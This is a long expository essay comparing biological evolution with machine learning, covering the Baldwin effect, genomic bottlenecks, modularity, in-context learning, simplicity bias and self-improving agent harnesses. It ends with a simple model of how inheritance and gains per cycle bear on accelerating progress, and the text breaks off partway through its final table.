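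In most animals, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, called the germ line, separate from the rest of the body early in development. Learning changes connections between neurons, and no known process writes those changes into the DNA of an egg or sperm. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* relates this limit to the central dogma of molecular genetics, which holds that information does not flow from proteins back into genes. What an animal learns can still affect its descendants' genes, but only indirectly, by changing which animals reproduce.

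The barrier has exceptions. Bacteria have no separate germ line, and many can store a fragment of an attacking virus's DNA in their own genome, so their descendants inherit the resistance. Plants grow flowers from ordinary shoots, so a mutation in one branch can end up in its seeds. In roundworms, small RNA molecules that silence genes can pass through eggs and sperm for several generations. These routes can transmit a specific defence, a chance mutation or the silencing of a gene, but not the wiring of a trained brain. Human culture passes on learned knowledge, but each child still has to learn it.

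Even with a route from the brain to the germ line, passing on learned results would require working out which genes to change, as Hinton and Nowlan (1987) pointed out in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Suppose practice has strengthened one set of connections in a musician's brain. Each gene may affect a huge number of connections, and its effect depends on development, experience and chance. To have a child born with the same connections, one would have to work backwards from the desired brain to the genes that would produce it.

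MAML does not have this problem, because its inner and outer loops update the same parameters. The adapted parameters θ′ could replace θ directly, but MAML discards them by design. Reptile, a simpler method that OpenAI researchers published in 2018, moves θ slightly towards the adapted parameters from each task, so it is partly Lamarckian. However, training on many different tasks keeps θ from settling on the solution to any one of them.

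### How much a genome can hold

A genome is also too small to store a trained mammalian brain connection by connection. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimated the size of the gap. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries at most 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or a little under 1 gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would need

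37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome encoded nothing else. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate for the brain, one bit per synapse, and the diagram is still more than 16,000 times too large.

The limit does not apply to every animal. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which needs about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold 200 million bits, so if worms do not inherit what their parents learned, lack of space is not the reason.

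Larger animals have to inherit rules for wiring a brain, which development carries out. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. The rules can still specify a lot of behavior. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A spider is born ready to hunt. For such animals, the learned abilities lost when an individual dies may be a small part of what it could do.

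Zador contrasts this with transfer learning, in which engineers start a new task from a network already trained on a related one, usually copying all or most of its connection strengths. Zador suggests that a bottleneck favours more general rules because it leaves no room for the details of any one life.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a short binary label. A much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, adjusted the genome to reproduce the resulting strengths, rebuilt the large network from the genome, and repeated the cycle.

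A genome of 1,973 parameters produced a network of 636,010 parameters for recognising handwritten digits. The network got 94% of digits right before any further training, compared with about 98% for one trained in full. Another genome produced a network 92 times its size for sorting photographs into ten categories. That network got 76% right before any further training, compared with 89% after full training.

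The team then moved the photograph network to a new task, recognising house numbers. Starting from the compressed genome worked as well as copying every connection strength. When they transferred only the first layer, the genome did better than copying, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random strengths, probably because those layers were specific to the old categories.

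An experiment with a simulated running animal showed more clearly how copied knowledge can hinder later learning. Networks trained without compression often moved forward by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while networks built from a genome about five times smaller ran normally. When the team increased gravity by 50%, both did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much faster. Shuvaev and colleagues attribute the difference to the odd strategies, which did not work under the new gravity and had to be unlearned by the uncompressed networks.

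Compression did not always help. A genome trained on digits slowed learning on clothing images, and on photographs the compressed networks started at a higher level but learned no faster than others. The experiment also removed the germ-line barrier, because each trained network directly altered the genome, a step Shuvaev and colleagues describe as Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic. Their results therefore show the effect of a small channel, whatever the reason for its size. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) cites several theoretical arguments that such compression is critical to flexible intelligence, but these experiments support a narrower claim, that compression sometimes filters out habits that would not transfer.

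### The Baldwin effect

Hinton and Nowlan's original simulation of the Baldwin effect used a neural network that has 20 possible connections and is useful only if all 20 are right. One gene controls each connection and comes in three forms. Form 1 makes the connection, form 0 omits it, and form ? leaves it to learning. In *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), a commentary that restates the simulation, form 1 is the right choice.

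In the settings Houghton gives, there are 1,000 agents, and each gene starts as ? (undecided) with probability 0.5 and as 1 or 0 with probability 0.25 each. In every generation, an agent has 1,000 trials, and it sets its undecided connections at random in each one. An agent that finds the right combination keeps it. Agents that succeed earlier are more likely to become parents, but their offspring inherit the original genes, including the undecided ones.

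An agent with even one 0 can never succeed. The chance of starting with no 0s is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so only about three of the first 1,000 agents can succeed. One of these with ten undecided genes has a 62% chance of finding the answer within 1,000 trials, while one with five needs 32 trials on average. Each additional correct gene makes success come sooner, so selection can favour it.

By about generation 20, the wrong form had disappeared. That took about 20,000 agents, whereas 20 connections have more than a million possible combinations. Learning reduced the number of organisms needed but not the number of trials, since 20,000 agents can run up to 20 million trials between them. Hinton and Nowlan argue that this is a good tradeoff because a trial takes an animal far less time and energy than producing another animal.

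The same search without learning never succeeded. Even if it had produced an agent with the right combination, that agent would probably have mated with one that lacked it, and their offspring would have lost it.

The genes ended up specifying only part of the network. The population settled at about 55% form 1 and 45% form ?, which leaves nine connections for a typical agent to learn. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to fix the last few connections, because learning sets them almost at once. But learning nine connections takes 512 trials on average, about half an agent's life, so weak selection can't be the whole reason. Chance probably contributed. If the first successful agents all had ? at some position, their descendants could take over the population before any agent with a 1 there succeeded, and breeding alone could not bring the 1 back.

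The effect requires an organism to recognise when it has succeeded, or it would go on changing a network that already works. Hinton and Nowlan also accept that learning does little to help evolution if fitness already rises smoothly towards the best design. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to the benefits of learning and too little to its drawbacks. In the simulation, the drawback is that learning takes time. If it were instant, an agent with ten undecided genes would do as well as one with none, and selection would not favour the second.

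### Copying in fixed and changing conditions

Inheriting learned results directly would not always help offspring. Suppose the best value of a trait is either 1 or −1, and learning closes 80% of the gap between an animal's value at birth and the best value. Animals that are always born at 0 finish life with a gap of 0.2. Animals born with their parent's learned value do better as long as conditions stay the same, because their gap falls towards zero over the generations.

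If the best value flips every generation, however, those that inherit learned values are born adapted to the wrong conditions and finish with a gap of about 0.33. If it flips every second generation, their average gap is 0.23, still worse than 0.2. Inheriting learned values does better only when conditions last for at least three generations, with an average gap of 0.16. A learner that discards its results does better when changes are frequent, provided it starts from a good compromise, which MAML's outer loop is meant to find.

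Copying learned results can also fail when the environment stays the same. Benito and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which Whitley, Gordon and Mathias analysed a problem with four-bit strings. On some problems of this kind, Lamarckian search got stuck on an inferior solution while Baldwinian search found the best one. Benito and colleagues proved a much more general result about a problem designed to mislead the search, and its mechanism explains why copying can be harmful.

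In their problem, a long string is divided into blocks of k bits, and the algorithm has to fill the blocks with ones from left to right. Within the current block, having fewer ones scores higher, except that all ones scores highest. With k = 4, a search that only makes single-bit improvements therefore turns 0001 and 0011 back into 0000, but it turns 0111 into 1111.

An algorithm without learning is stuck at 0000 until one mutation flips all four bits together. A Lamarckian algorithm needs mutation to flip only three bits, because its search flips the fourth. But those three must flip at once, because the algorithm replaces any offspring containing one or two 1s with the improved version its search finds, 0000. A Baldwinian algorithm gives 0001 and 0011 the same score as 0000 but leaves the strings unchanged, so it can drift to 0011. A single further mutation can then produce 0111, which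 the search can turn into 1111.

For a string of n bits, the expected number of rounds grows as

- n^(k+1) without learning
- n^k with Lamarckian inheritance
- n² with Baldwinian inheritance.

Each round of the Lamarckian and Baldwinian versions includes a search, which takes time. If every step of that search takes n evaluations, the total for blocks of size k is n^(k+1) evaluations for the Darwinian and Lamarckian versions and n⁴ for the Baldwinian one. The Baldwinian version is then slower for blocks of two, equally fast for blocks of three, and faster for blocks of four or more.

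Benito and colleagues also ran the algorithms on standard problems about networks of points and links. One was to find the largest set of points with no links between them. On one collection of large random networks, Baldwinian search found sets of 42.1 points on average, Lamarckian search 37.8, and search without an improvement step 30.7. The improvement step here only removed points that broke the rule, so it was closer to repair than to learning. On a second problem, dividing the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them, copying made almost no difference.

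The Baldwinian populations stayed more varied throughout, which probably helped on the first problem. Variety alone was not enough, since the populations without an improvement step were also more varied than the Lamarckian ones and did worse. Baldwinian search also used more computing time because it had to repeat improvements that a Lamarckian population would have inherited.

Copying learned results to offspring works better on other problems. *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks* cites work by Ku and Mak on networks with feedback connections, in which Lamarckian inheritance improved the search and the Baldwin effect did not. Offspring that inherit learned results don't have to relearn them, so inheritance should help most when learning takes a lot of time or computation, conditions are stable and the learned solution is close to the best one available.

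### What AI systems pass on

Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, copies learned results in full. Many networks train side by side with different settings, such as the size of each training step. From time to time, the method replaces the parameters and settings of the weakest networks with those of the strongest, changes the copied settings slightly, and continues training from there. No germ-line barrier or bottleneck applies, but like other Lamarckian searches, the method may overwrite a slow-starting network that would later have overtaken the others.

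Distillation passes on behaviour instead of parameters. Engineers train a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a dog, 25% a wolf and 5% a cat, the student learns from all three numbers, which carry more information than the label "dog". The student can differ from the teacher in size and structure because nobody has to match up their parameters. Training finds parameters that produce the right outputs, which avoids the difficulty that Hinton and Nowlan described. Developers also train new models on text, code and solutions that earlier models wrote. In both cases, the new model can pick up the old one's mistakes along with its skills.

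Agents can carry improvements forward in the language model's parameters or in the harness around it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes parameter changes as slower but more stable, and harness changes as faster and easier to undo. A new harness inherits its parent's code by default, and it may inherit much more. *DarwinX*, which Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) built at Salesforce, stores each harness version's code along with the edit that produced that version, its score on every task, evidence from its attempts and a summary of lessons. All later versions can draw on a shared memory of what worked and what made things worse.

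DarwinX also merges edits from separate lines of descent when they solve different tasks, and keeps the merged version only if it solves every task that any of its parents solved. Sexual recombination also combines lineages, but without such a guarantee. Its use of failures differs even more from biology. A failed version in DarwinX can keep every later version from making the same edit, whereas a lineage that dies out leaves its competitors no record of which mutations killed it. The evolved harness solved 68.3% of tasks held out from one search, 7.3 percentage points more than the original, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the records from that of the inherited code.

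| System | What the next cycle receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Genes, and whatever parents teach or transmit by other routes | Most of the connections that learning changed |
| MAML | Adjusted starting parameters | The parameters adapted to each task |
| Population-based training | A stronger network's parameters and settings | The parameters of the network it replaces |
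| Distillation | The teacher's outputs | The teacher's own parameters |
| Agent harnesses | Code, and in some systems scores, records and lessons | Changes to the language model, which stays fixed |

### The value of a lineage's history

*HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured what the records add, using the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). In HGM, the language model that edits an agent sees the agent's code and recent failures but not the history of earlier edits. On an online shopping task, 41.8% of the model's edits repeated a combination of aims that had already appeared in the search.

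The main comparison used a travel-planning task, in which an agent has to produce itineraries that satisfy many constraints. Both versions of the search gave the editor the parent's code and failures. One also gave it a summary of the parent's ancestry, which listed each edit, how the score changed, which kinds of error became more or less common, and how the agent's behaviour changed.

| | Without history | With history |
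|---|---|---|
| Children that did better than their parent | 31.3% | 41.0% |
| Shared test cases that got worse | 37.6% | 31.9% |
| Similarity of an edit's goal to earlier goals in its lineage (0 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The history made a successful edit about 1.3 times as likely, a gain of log₂ 1.3, or about 0.4 bits per success, by the measure applied earlier to directed edits. Most children still failed to improve on their parents. On the shopping task, adding the history raised the best agent's score from 84.0 to 88.2 out of 100 after 1,000 evaluations, although the search had already used half of the tasks behind that score.

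The comparison has two weaknesses. The two searches may not have chosen equally good parents, and a poor parent is easier to beat. The editor with the history also received more text, and Paul and colleagues did not test whether an irrelevant history of the same length would have helped. The lower rate of repetition suggests that the history's content mattered, since the editor apparently avoided some of what its lineage had already tried.

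Because every child in both versions inherited its parent's code, the experiment measured only the additional value of the record. To isolate the value of inheritance as a whole, researchers could vary code and record separately, with the same starting agent, editor, tests and computing budget:

| | Editor sees no history | Editor sees the lineage's history |
|---|---|---|
| Each edit starts from the original code | Nothing carries over | Only the record carries over |
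| Each edit starts from the parent's code | Only the code carries over | Both carry over |

Another version would inherit the parent's code and the record of an unrelated lineage, to control for the extra text. The researchers should compare the best agents' scores on tasks kept out of the search, because a child's gain over its parent isn't comparable across versions when the parents differ. If agents that inherit only the record score nearly as well as those that inherit only the code, much of what a lineage gains is knowledge that an editor could use to rebuild the code.

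The test should also include a change of task, since experiments on a fixed task would miss the main drawback of copying. After some rounds, the researchers would switch from travel planning to shopping, for example, and record the score just after the switch and the gain over the following rounds. Inherited code might slow improvement after the switch, as copied connection strengths did for the simulated runners when gravity increased.

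Offspring can also inherit only part of what their parents learned. In *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments*, Sasaki and Tokoro (1999) varied how much of their parents' learning simulated networks inherited, in a world where they had to tell food from poison. Researchers could do the same with agents by passing on none, a quarter, half or all of a parent's edits, and by switching tasks at different intervals. If outdated edits hinder agents as outdated traits hindered the animals in the flipping-trait example, the best share to inherit should fall as tasks switch more often.

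## Whether the outer objective is stated or left to circumstances

Engineers who build outer loops usually write a formula for what to keep. MAML's formula, for instance, covers a set of tasks that its designers chose. An organism's fitness depends on where and when it lives and on which other organisms live there, so fitness is not a formula of this kind, even though biologists often say that evolution maximises it.

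### Fitness as a moving target

*Frequency dependence 3.0* (Metz and Geritz, 2016) uses invasion fitness, the rate at which a rare mutant would multiply in an environment that the current residents have shaped. The residents' invasion fitness is zero, since an established population neither grows without limit nor dies out in the long run. A mutant with positive fitness can spread, but once it takes over, it becomes the resident and its fitness falls to zero. By contrast, a given set of parameters has the same MAML loss whatever other candidates exist.

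Selection can only have a consistent long-run target if one can rank all types so that each can invade those below it. Metz and Geritz consider such a ranking exceedingly rare in realistic models. Without one, type A may displace B, B displace C, and C displace A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

*Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* reports a yeast lineage that acquired beneficial mutations over 1,000 generations, yet a clone from its last generation lost in direct competition with its own ancestor. The lineage came from one of about 600 populations evolved in the same sugary medium. *Failure to progress* (Greig and Ono, 2021) describes the part played by a "killer" virus inside the cells, which makes its host release a toxin and also protects the host from it. The lineage stopped making the toxin and later lost its resistance. Losing resistance did no harm among neighbours that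 no longer made the toxin either, but it left the yeast vulnerable to the original strain.

Selection can also lower the average fitness of a whole population. Suppose type A always has a fitness 0.1 higher than type B, but everyone does worse as A becomes common. If p is the share of A, let

W_A = 1.1 − 0.3p and W_B = 1 − 0.3p

A spreads at every step, yet average fitness is 1 − 0.2p, which falls from 1 to 0.8 as A's share of the population, p, rises from 0 to 1. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* splits such a change into two parts. Here, replacing B with A adds 0.1 and the worsening conditions subtract 0.3. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* gives the real example of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. A type adapted to sharing host cells with many other viruses outcompetes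 the residents when it is rare, but average fitness is lower after it takes over.

The idea that selection maximises fitness owes much to the statistician R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem", which equates the rise in mean fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is never negative, so the theorem seemed to mean that populations always become better adapted. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts how later work showed that mean fitness can fall, either for the reason just given or because recombination breaks up good combinations of genes. On a newer reading, the theorem is exactly true but covers only the first part of the change, the 0.1 in the example. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, distinguishes four principles that people mean by "selection maximises fitness" and argues that none implies another.

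A written objective can be relative too. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent kept changing, but the rules of chess still defined a win. Conversely, selection may push in a fairly steady direction when the environment is steady. The yeast team was surprised by its result and reports it for one population out of about 600.

### Goals that share sub-goals

Circumstances can shape evolvability even when nobody has made it a goal. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of networks whose task kept changing, though every new task combined the same smaller problems. They called these changing tasks modularly varying goals. The networks became modular, and the populations seemed to move to a region where good solutions to all the goals lay close together. Networks that evolved under a constant goal were not modular and adapted more slowly to new tasks.

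Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, asked whether such networks could also cope with goals they had never met. They evolved simulated electronic circuits with four inputs, each either true or false. One goal was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Every 20 generations, the program could replace one XOR with EQ, which is true if the inputs match. This reverses the correct answer for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so it is a large change in behaviour.

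After a few thousand generations, the circuits often adapted to a change of goal within a single generation, with only one or two mutations. Circuits evolved under a constant goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. Parter and colleagues traced the difference to positions in the genome they call genetic triggers, where a single mutation converted one module from XOR to EQ and left the rest of the circuit almost unchanged.

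Circuits with the two histories then competed on new goals. When the new goal combined familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, descendants of the circuits from changing environments took over in about 75% of runs. When one part was entirely new, they took over in about 70%. When the goal was a random function, the two sides won about equally often. A second model, which evolved the folded shapes of RNA molecules, gave a similar result for new combinations (68%) but no significant advantage when one part was new.

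The circuits had therefore generalised, but only to goals with the same structure as the earlier ones, in which one function handles x and y, another handles w and z, and a third combines the two answers. Of the 65,536 possible functions of four true-or-false inputs, 520 have this structure, or less than 1%. This kind of evolvability arises only when environments vary in a regular way, and it helps in the next environment only if that environment shares the regularity.

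The adaptable circuits usually contained more components than the task required. When Parter and colleagues held the goal constant and slightly favoured smaller circuits, most of the adaptability disappeared within a few tens of generations.

### A cost on connections

Nobody knows how many natural environments vary in this modular way, or whether they change often enough. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a cause of modularity that doesn't require the environment to change, which is that connections take resources to build and maintain. In brains, for instance, natural selection seems to have kept the total length of wiring short.

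Their networks took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both halves contained a target pattern. In some populations, selection favored only correct answers. In others, it also favored shorter connections, though only 25% of the time. The task stayed the same for 25,000 generations.

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection cost |
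|---|---|---|
| Median score | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity (Q, higher is more modular) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt when "both halves" became "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt to the reverse change | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from further runs that started with networks that already had perfect scores. Many networks without modules could also solve the original task, so selection for correct answers did not favor modular ones. The cost removed non-modular networks from the population, and the modular ones that remained happened to adapt faster because the new task had the same two halves as the original.

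In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also leads to modules within modules, which speed up adaptation even after accounting for modularity. Modularity also depends on how mutations work. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply it by a random number. Adding rarely produced modules, but multiplying did so on modular tasks without any connection cost, because a connection already close to zero tends to stay there.

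Populations can also adapt quickly without modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites that kept adapting to each other. The hosts' gene networks produced new traits by becoming very sensitive to mutation, and they did not become more modular under any settings the researchers tried.

In all these simulations, a programmer wrote the immediate goal and, in some cases, a penalty on wiring. Neither formula included evolvability. It came from the schedule of goals, the wiring penalty or the form of the mutations, which nobody sets in nature.

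### How evolution fits its past too closely

An engineer who trains a network can test it on examples kept out of training and stop when its performance on them gets worse, but natural selection has no such check. *How evolution learns to generalise* examines what happens without this check, using the same kind of gene network as Kounios and colleagues.

The simulated organisms resembled insects with four features, such as forewings and a tail, that could each be present or absent. Eight combinations formed a family, and the populations encountered only three of them, one after another. The researchers then gave the evolved networks random gene activity to see which insects they tended to produce.

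The result depended on how fast the environment changed. When it switched every two generations, the networks produced a single compromise insect that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every 4 million generations, they produced only the first target. Both are cases of under-fitting, where a system fails to capture even the examples it was given. When the environment switched every 40,000 generations, the networks could produce all three targets and three new members of the family, but they were still too strongly biased towards the targets, which is over-fitting. No rate of change led the networks to produce the whole family.

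The networks over-fitted gradually. At first, their match to both past environments and the whole family improved. Then their match to the whole family got worse while their match to past environments kept improving. Random noise in the environment delayed this decline. A penalty proportional to the strength of connections stopped it, but the networks still did not produce the whole family. Only a penalty that favoured fewer connections brought the error to zero.

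With only three examples, unrelated features can go together by chance. If the forewings and tail happen to match in most of them, selection will build a connection between the two. A penalty on strong connections weakens this link, whereas a penalty that shrinks all connections equally can remove it. The links within each feature survive because every environment reinforces them. This advantage depends on the features really being independent and on the size of the penalty. The networks generalised perfectly at a penalty strength of 0.22 but learned nothing at 0.4. An engineer can try both values, while a lineage has whatever penalty its biology imposes.

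### Learning to learn as a by-product of prediction

Machines can also acquire a learning ability that nobody set as an objective. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text. Given a few French words with their English translations, followed by another French word, the model can often translate the last word with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes it as emergent meta-learning, with training as the outer loop and learning from the prompt as the inner loop.

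The outer objective here is written down, but it covers only prediction. It can still reward learning because it adds up the errors over a whole text, and the model can lower that total by learning from earlier words to predict later ones. How much this helps depends on the text.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated which properties of the training data lead to in-context learning. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels. In some sequences, which they call "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could also look back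 for the answer. The test used new characters with arbitrary labels, so memorised labels were no help.

In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose, when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, and when a character could have different labels in different sequences. Similarly, in natural language, names and topics come in clusters, most words are rare, and many words change meaning with context.

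The ability was fragile. In some runs it appeared early and then faded as the networks memorised more. Networks usually learned either to look back or to memorise, but not both, unless a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions found in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not learn the ability from the same data.

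*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) extended the finding to DNA. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026), Breslow, Han and colleagues compared models trained on six kinds of data. They used 100 rules for transforming a string of eight bits, such as reversing it, and wrote the bits in a form each model could read, such as digits, DNA letters or pixels. Each prompt gave examples of one rule and a new string to transform. As a control, they shuffled the examples' outputs, so that the prompts still showed which outputs were common but not which input each belonged to.

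| Training data | Correct with true examples | Correct with shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| DNA | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| Integer sequences | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Images | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| Time series | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Proteins | 26.4% | 16.5% |

Much the same rules benefited from true examples in all the models except the image model. A model trained on chess games showed no benefit, and one trained on piano music gained only about one percentage point. Both were small, with about 50 million parameters, and Breslow and colleagues note that writing the prompts differently might have worked. Even so, training on structured data does not guarantee that a model will benefit from true examples, and no one can yet predict from a dataset whether it will.

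The by-product depends on the tasks in a prompt being at least partly related to those in training, much as Parter and colleagues' circuits needed goals with a familiar structure. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models given word sequences from an unfamiliar map formed an internal representation of the map but made little use of it when predicting.

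### Simplicity that nothing selected

Some regularities in evolved and trained systems come from neither selection nor a written objective. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with M keys has a 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing a particular 1,000-digit string. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, a 21-character command can print "01" 500 times, and the monkey has a 1 in M²¹ chance of typing that command. Outputs with short descriptions therefore become far more likely.

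Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that development treats genes in a similar way. For many genotype-phenotype maps, the probability that a random genotype produces phenotype p has an upper limit of

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where K(p) is approximately the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b depend on the map. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit.

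One study simulated tiles that assemble themselves into shapes, a simple model of how proteins join together. Every shape made of 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, 17 have the highest degrees of symmetry, yet those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in evolutionary runs. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles, but not why so many were symmetric. Real protein complexes and RNA molecules also tend to have simple structures. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* acknowledges that such evidence is harder to find for whole bodies.

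Neural networks have a similar bias. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave a small network random parameters many millions of times and recorded which function it computed each time. The network had seven true-or-false inputs, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They estimated that the probabilities of these functions ranged over 39 orders of magnitude, and all the likely functions were simple. After training, the network generalised well when the correct function was simple and badly when it was complex.

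One explanation Frank reviewed for the success of very large networks relies on this simplicity bias. It works only if real problems tend to have simple solutions. It is also incomplete because, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but nobody has proved one for the simplicity of an individual model. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the choice of function each artificial neuron applies to its input can strengthen or weaken the bias, and that a strong bias is sometimes harmful.

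These results make it harder to infer an objective from an outcome. A symmetric protein or a network that learns a simple rule may look like the product of selection for simplicity, even if simple variants were just the most common ones available.

### Direction against new problems

A written objective lets an outer loop compare candidates from different rounds on the same scale, and sometimes follow a gradient. It also lets the loop meet the objective in ways its designers did not intend. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains one way this happens, treating a network as if it were minimising the length of its rule plus the length of a list of corrections. Suppose a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 bits of corrections per example, while the proper rule takes 1,000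 bits and leaves 0.05. The shortcut gives the shorter total until there are 6,000 examples. A written loss can distinguish the two rules only through the examples it covers.

Systems can also outgrow an objective. Once every new agent passes all the tasks in a benchmark, developers can no longer use the scores to choose between agents. They then write a harder benchmark, with no formula for what it should contain. Even when each objective is explicit, circumstances partly determine how the objectives change over the years.

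When nobody states the objective, the environment can supply new problems without a designer. In Barnett and colleagues' tubes, for example, each type of bacterium created an opening for the other. But the new problems aren't necessarily harder. Those bacteria alternated between two states, and the yeast lineage eventually lost to its ancestor. Much of such adaptation may later be undone or may help only against the current neighbours.

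Engineers can combine the two approaches by writing a rule for changing the goal, as Kashtan and Alon did, or by having systems compete, as when AlphaZero played against itself. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) offers a mathematical explanation of why modularly varying goals can speed up evolution compared with a constant goal.

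To find out which approach produces better learners, researchers could run the same outer loop, with the same starting agents and computing budget, under four conditions: tasks that stay fixed, tasks that recombine shared parts, tasks that change at random, and tasks that the agents set for one another. They would then measure how quickly the final agents improve on new combinations of familiar parts, on tasks with one new part, and on unrelated tasks. They would also match each agent against its ancestors to detect circular change like that in the yeast. To detect shortcuts, they would compare each agent's score during the search with its score on held-out tasks.

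If training on recombined tasks helps agents only with related tasks, Parter and colleagues' result extends to agents, and designers will have to guess what kinds of problem their agents will face. If agents that set their own problems do better on unrelated tasks, that would be the best evidence for leaving the objective open. If agents trained on fixed tasks do as well on every test, changing the goals was wasted effort, at least at that budget. The researchers should repeat the comparison at several budgets, because agents trained on a fixed set of tasks may progress fastest at first and then have nothing left to learn from it.

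## Which differences bear on acceleration

Progress accelerates only if its proportional rate keeps rising. Some differences between evolution and machine learning can make one of them much faster without making it accelerate. A small illustrative model, which nobody has fitted to data, helps to separate these differences from those that cause acceleration.

### A model of inheritance and gain

Let K be the know-how that a lineage, or a line of AI systems, has at the start of a cycle. During the cycle K grows by a fraction g, and the next cycle receives a share h of the result:

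next K = h(1 + g)K

Suppose learning within each cycle increases know-how by 60% (g = 0.6). If half of the total carries over to the next cycle (h = 0.5), each cycle multiplies know-how by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so 100 units fall to 80, then 64, and are down to 11 after ten cycles. With the same learning but 95% carried over (h = 0.95), the factor is 1.52, and 100 units grow to 152, then 231, and reach about 6,600 after ten cycles.

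Know-how holds steady when h = 1/(1 + g), which is 0.625 here. A small rise in h past that point can therefore turn decline into growth, as Pope thinks happened when human culture began. But better inheritance cannot keep speeding up growth, because h cannot exceed 1, and going from 0.95 to 1 raises the growth factor only from 1.52 to 1.6.

Shortening the cycle also changes the growth rate only once. With a factor of 1.52 and one cycle a year, know-how grows by 52% a year. With two cycles a year it grows by 131%, since 1.52² is 2.31, and the rate then stays there. If the factor is 0.8, going from one cycle a year to two makes know-how fall by 36% a year instead of 20%.

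For growth to keep accelerating, g has to keep rising or cycles have to keep getting shorter. Cycles can't keep shrinking by the same proportion for long, because experiments take some minimum time. If the first cycle took 12 months and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles would fit into four years. Lasting acceleration therefore depends mostly on g.

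Two things change g. The improver may become more skilled, by a factor s each cycle, and the remaining improvements may become harder to find, by a factor d:

next g = g × s/d

If s is 1.2 and d is 1.1, g rises from 0.6 to 0.65 and then to 0.71. If s is 1.1 and d is 1.2, g falls to 0.55 and then to 0.50. With h at 0.95, growth stops after about 28 cycles, even though the improver has been getting better the whole time.

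### Where the four differences enter

| Difference | Place in the model | Effect on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Length and yield of a cycle | Cycle time and the size of g | A single rise in speed, unless cycles keep shortening or yields keep growing |
| What the outer loop selects | Whether g changes from cycle to cycle | Can sustain acceleration if improvers get better faster than improvements get harder |
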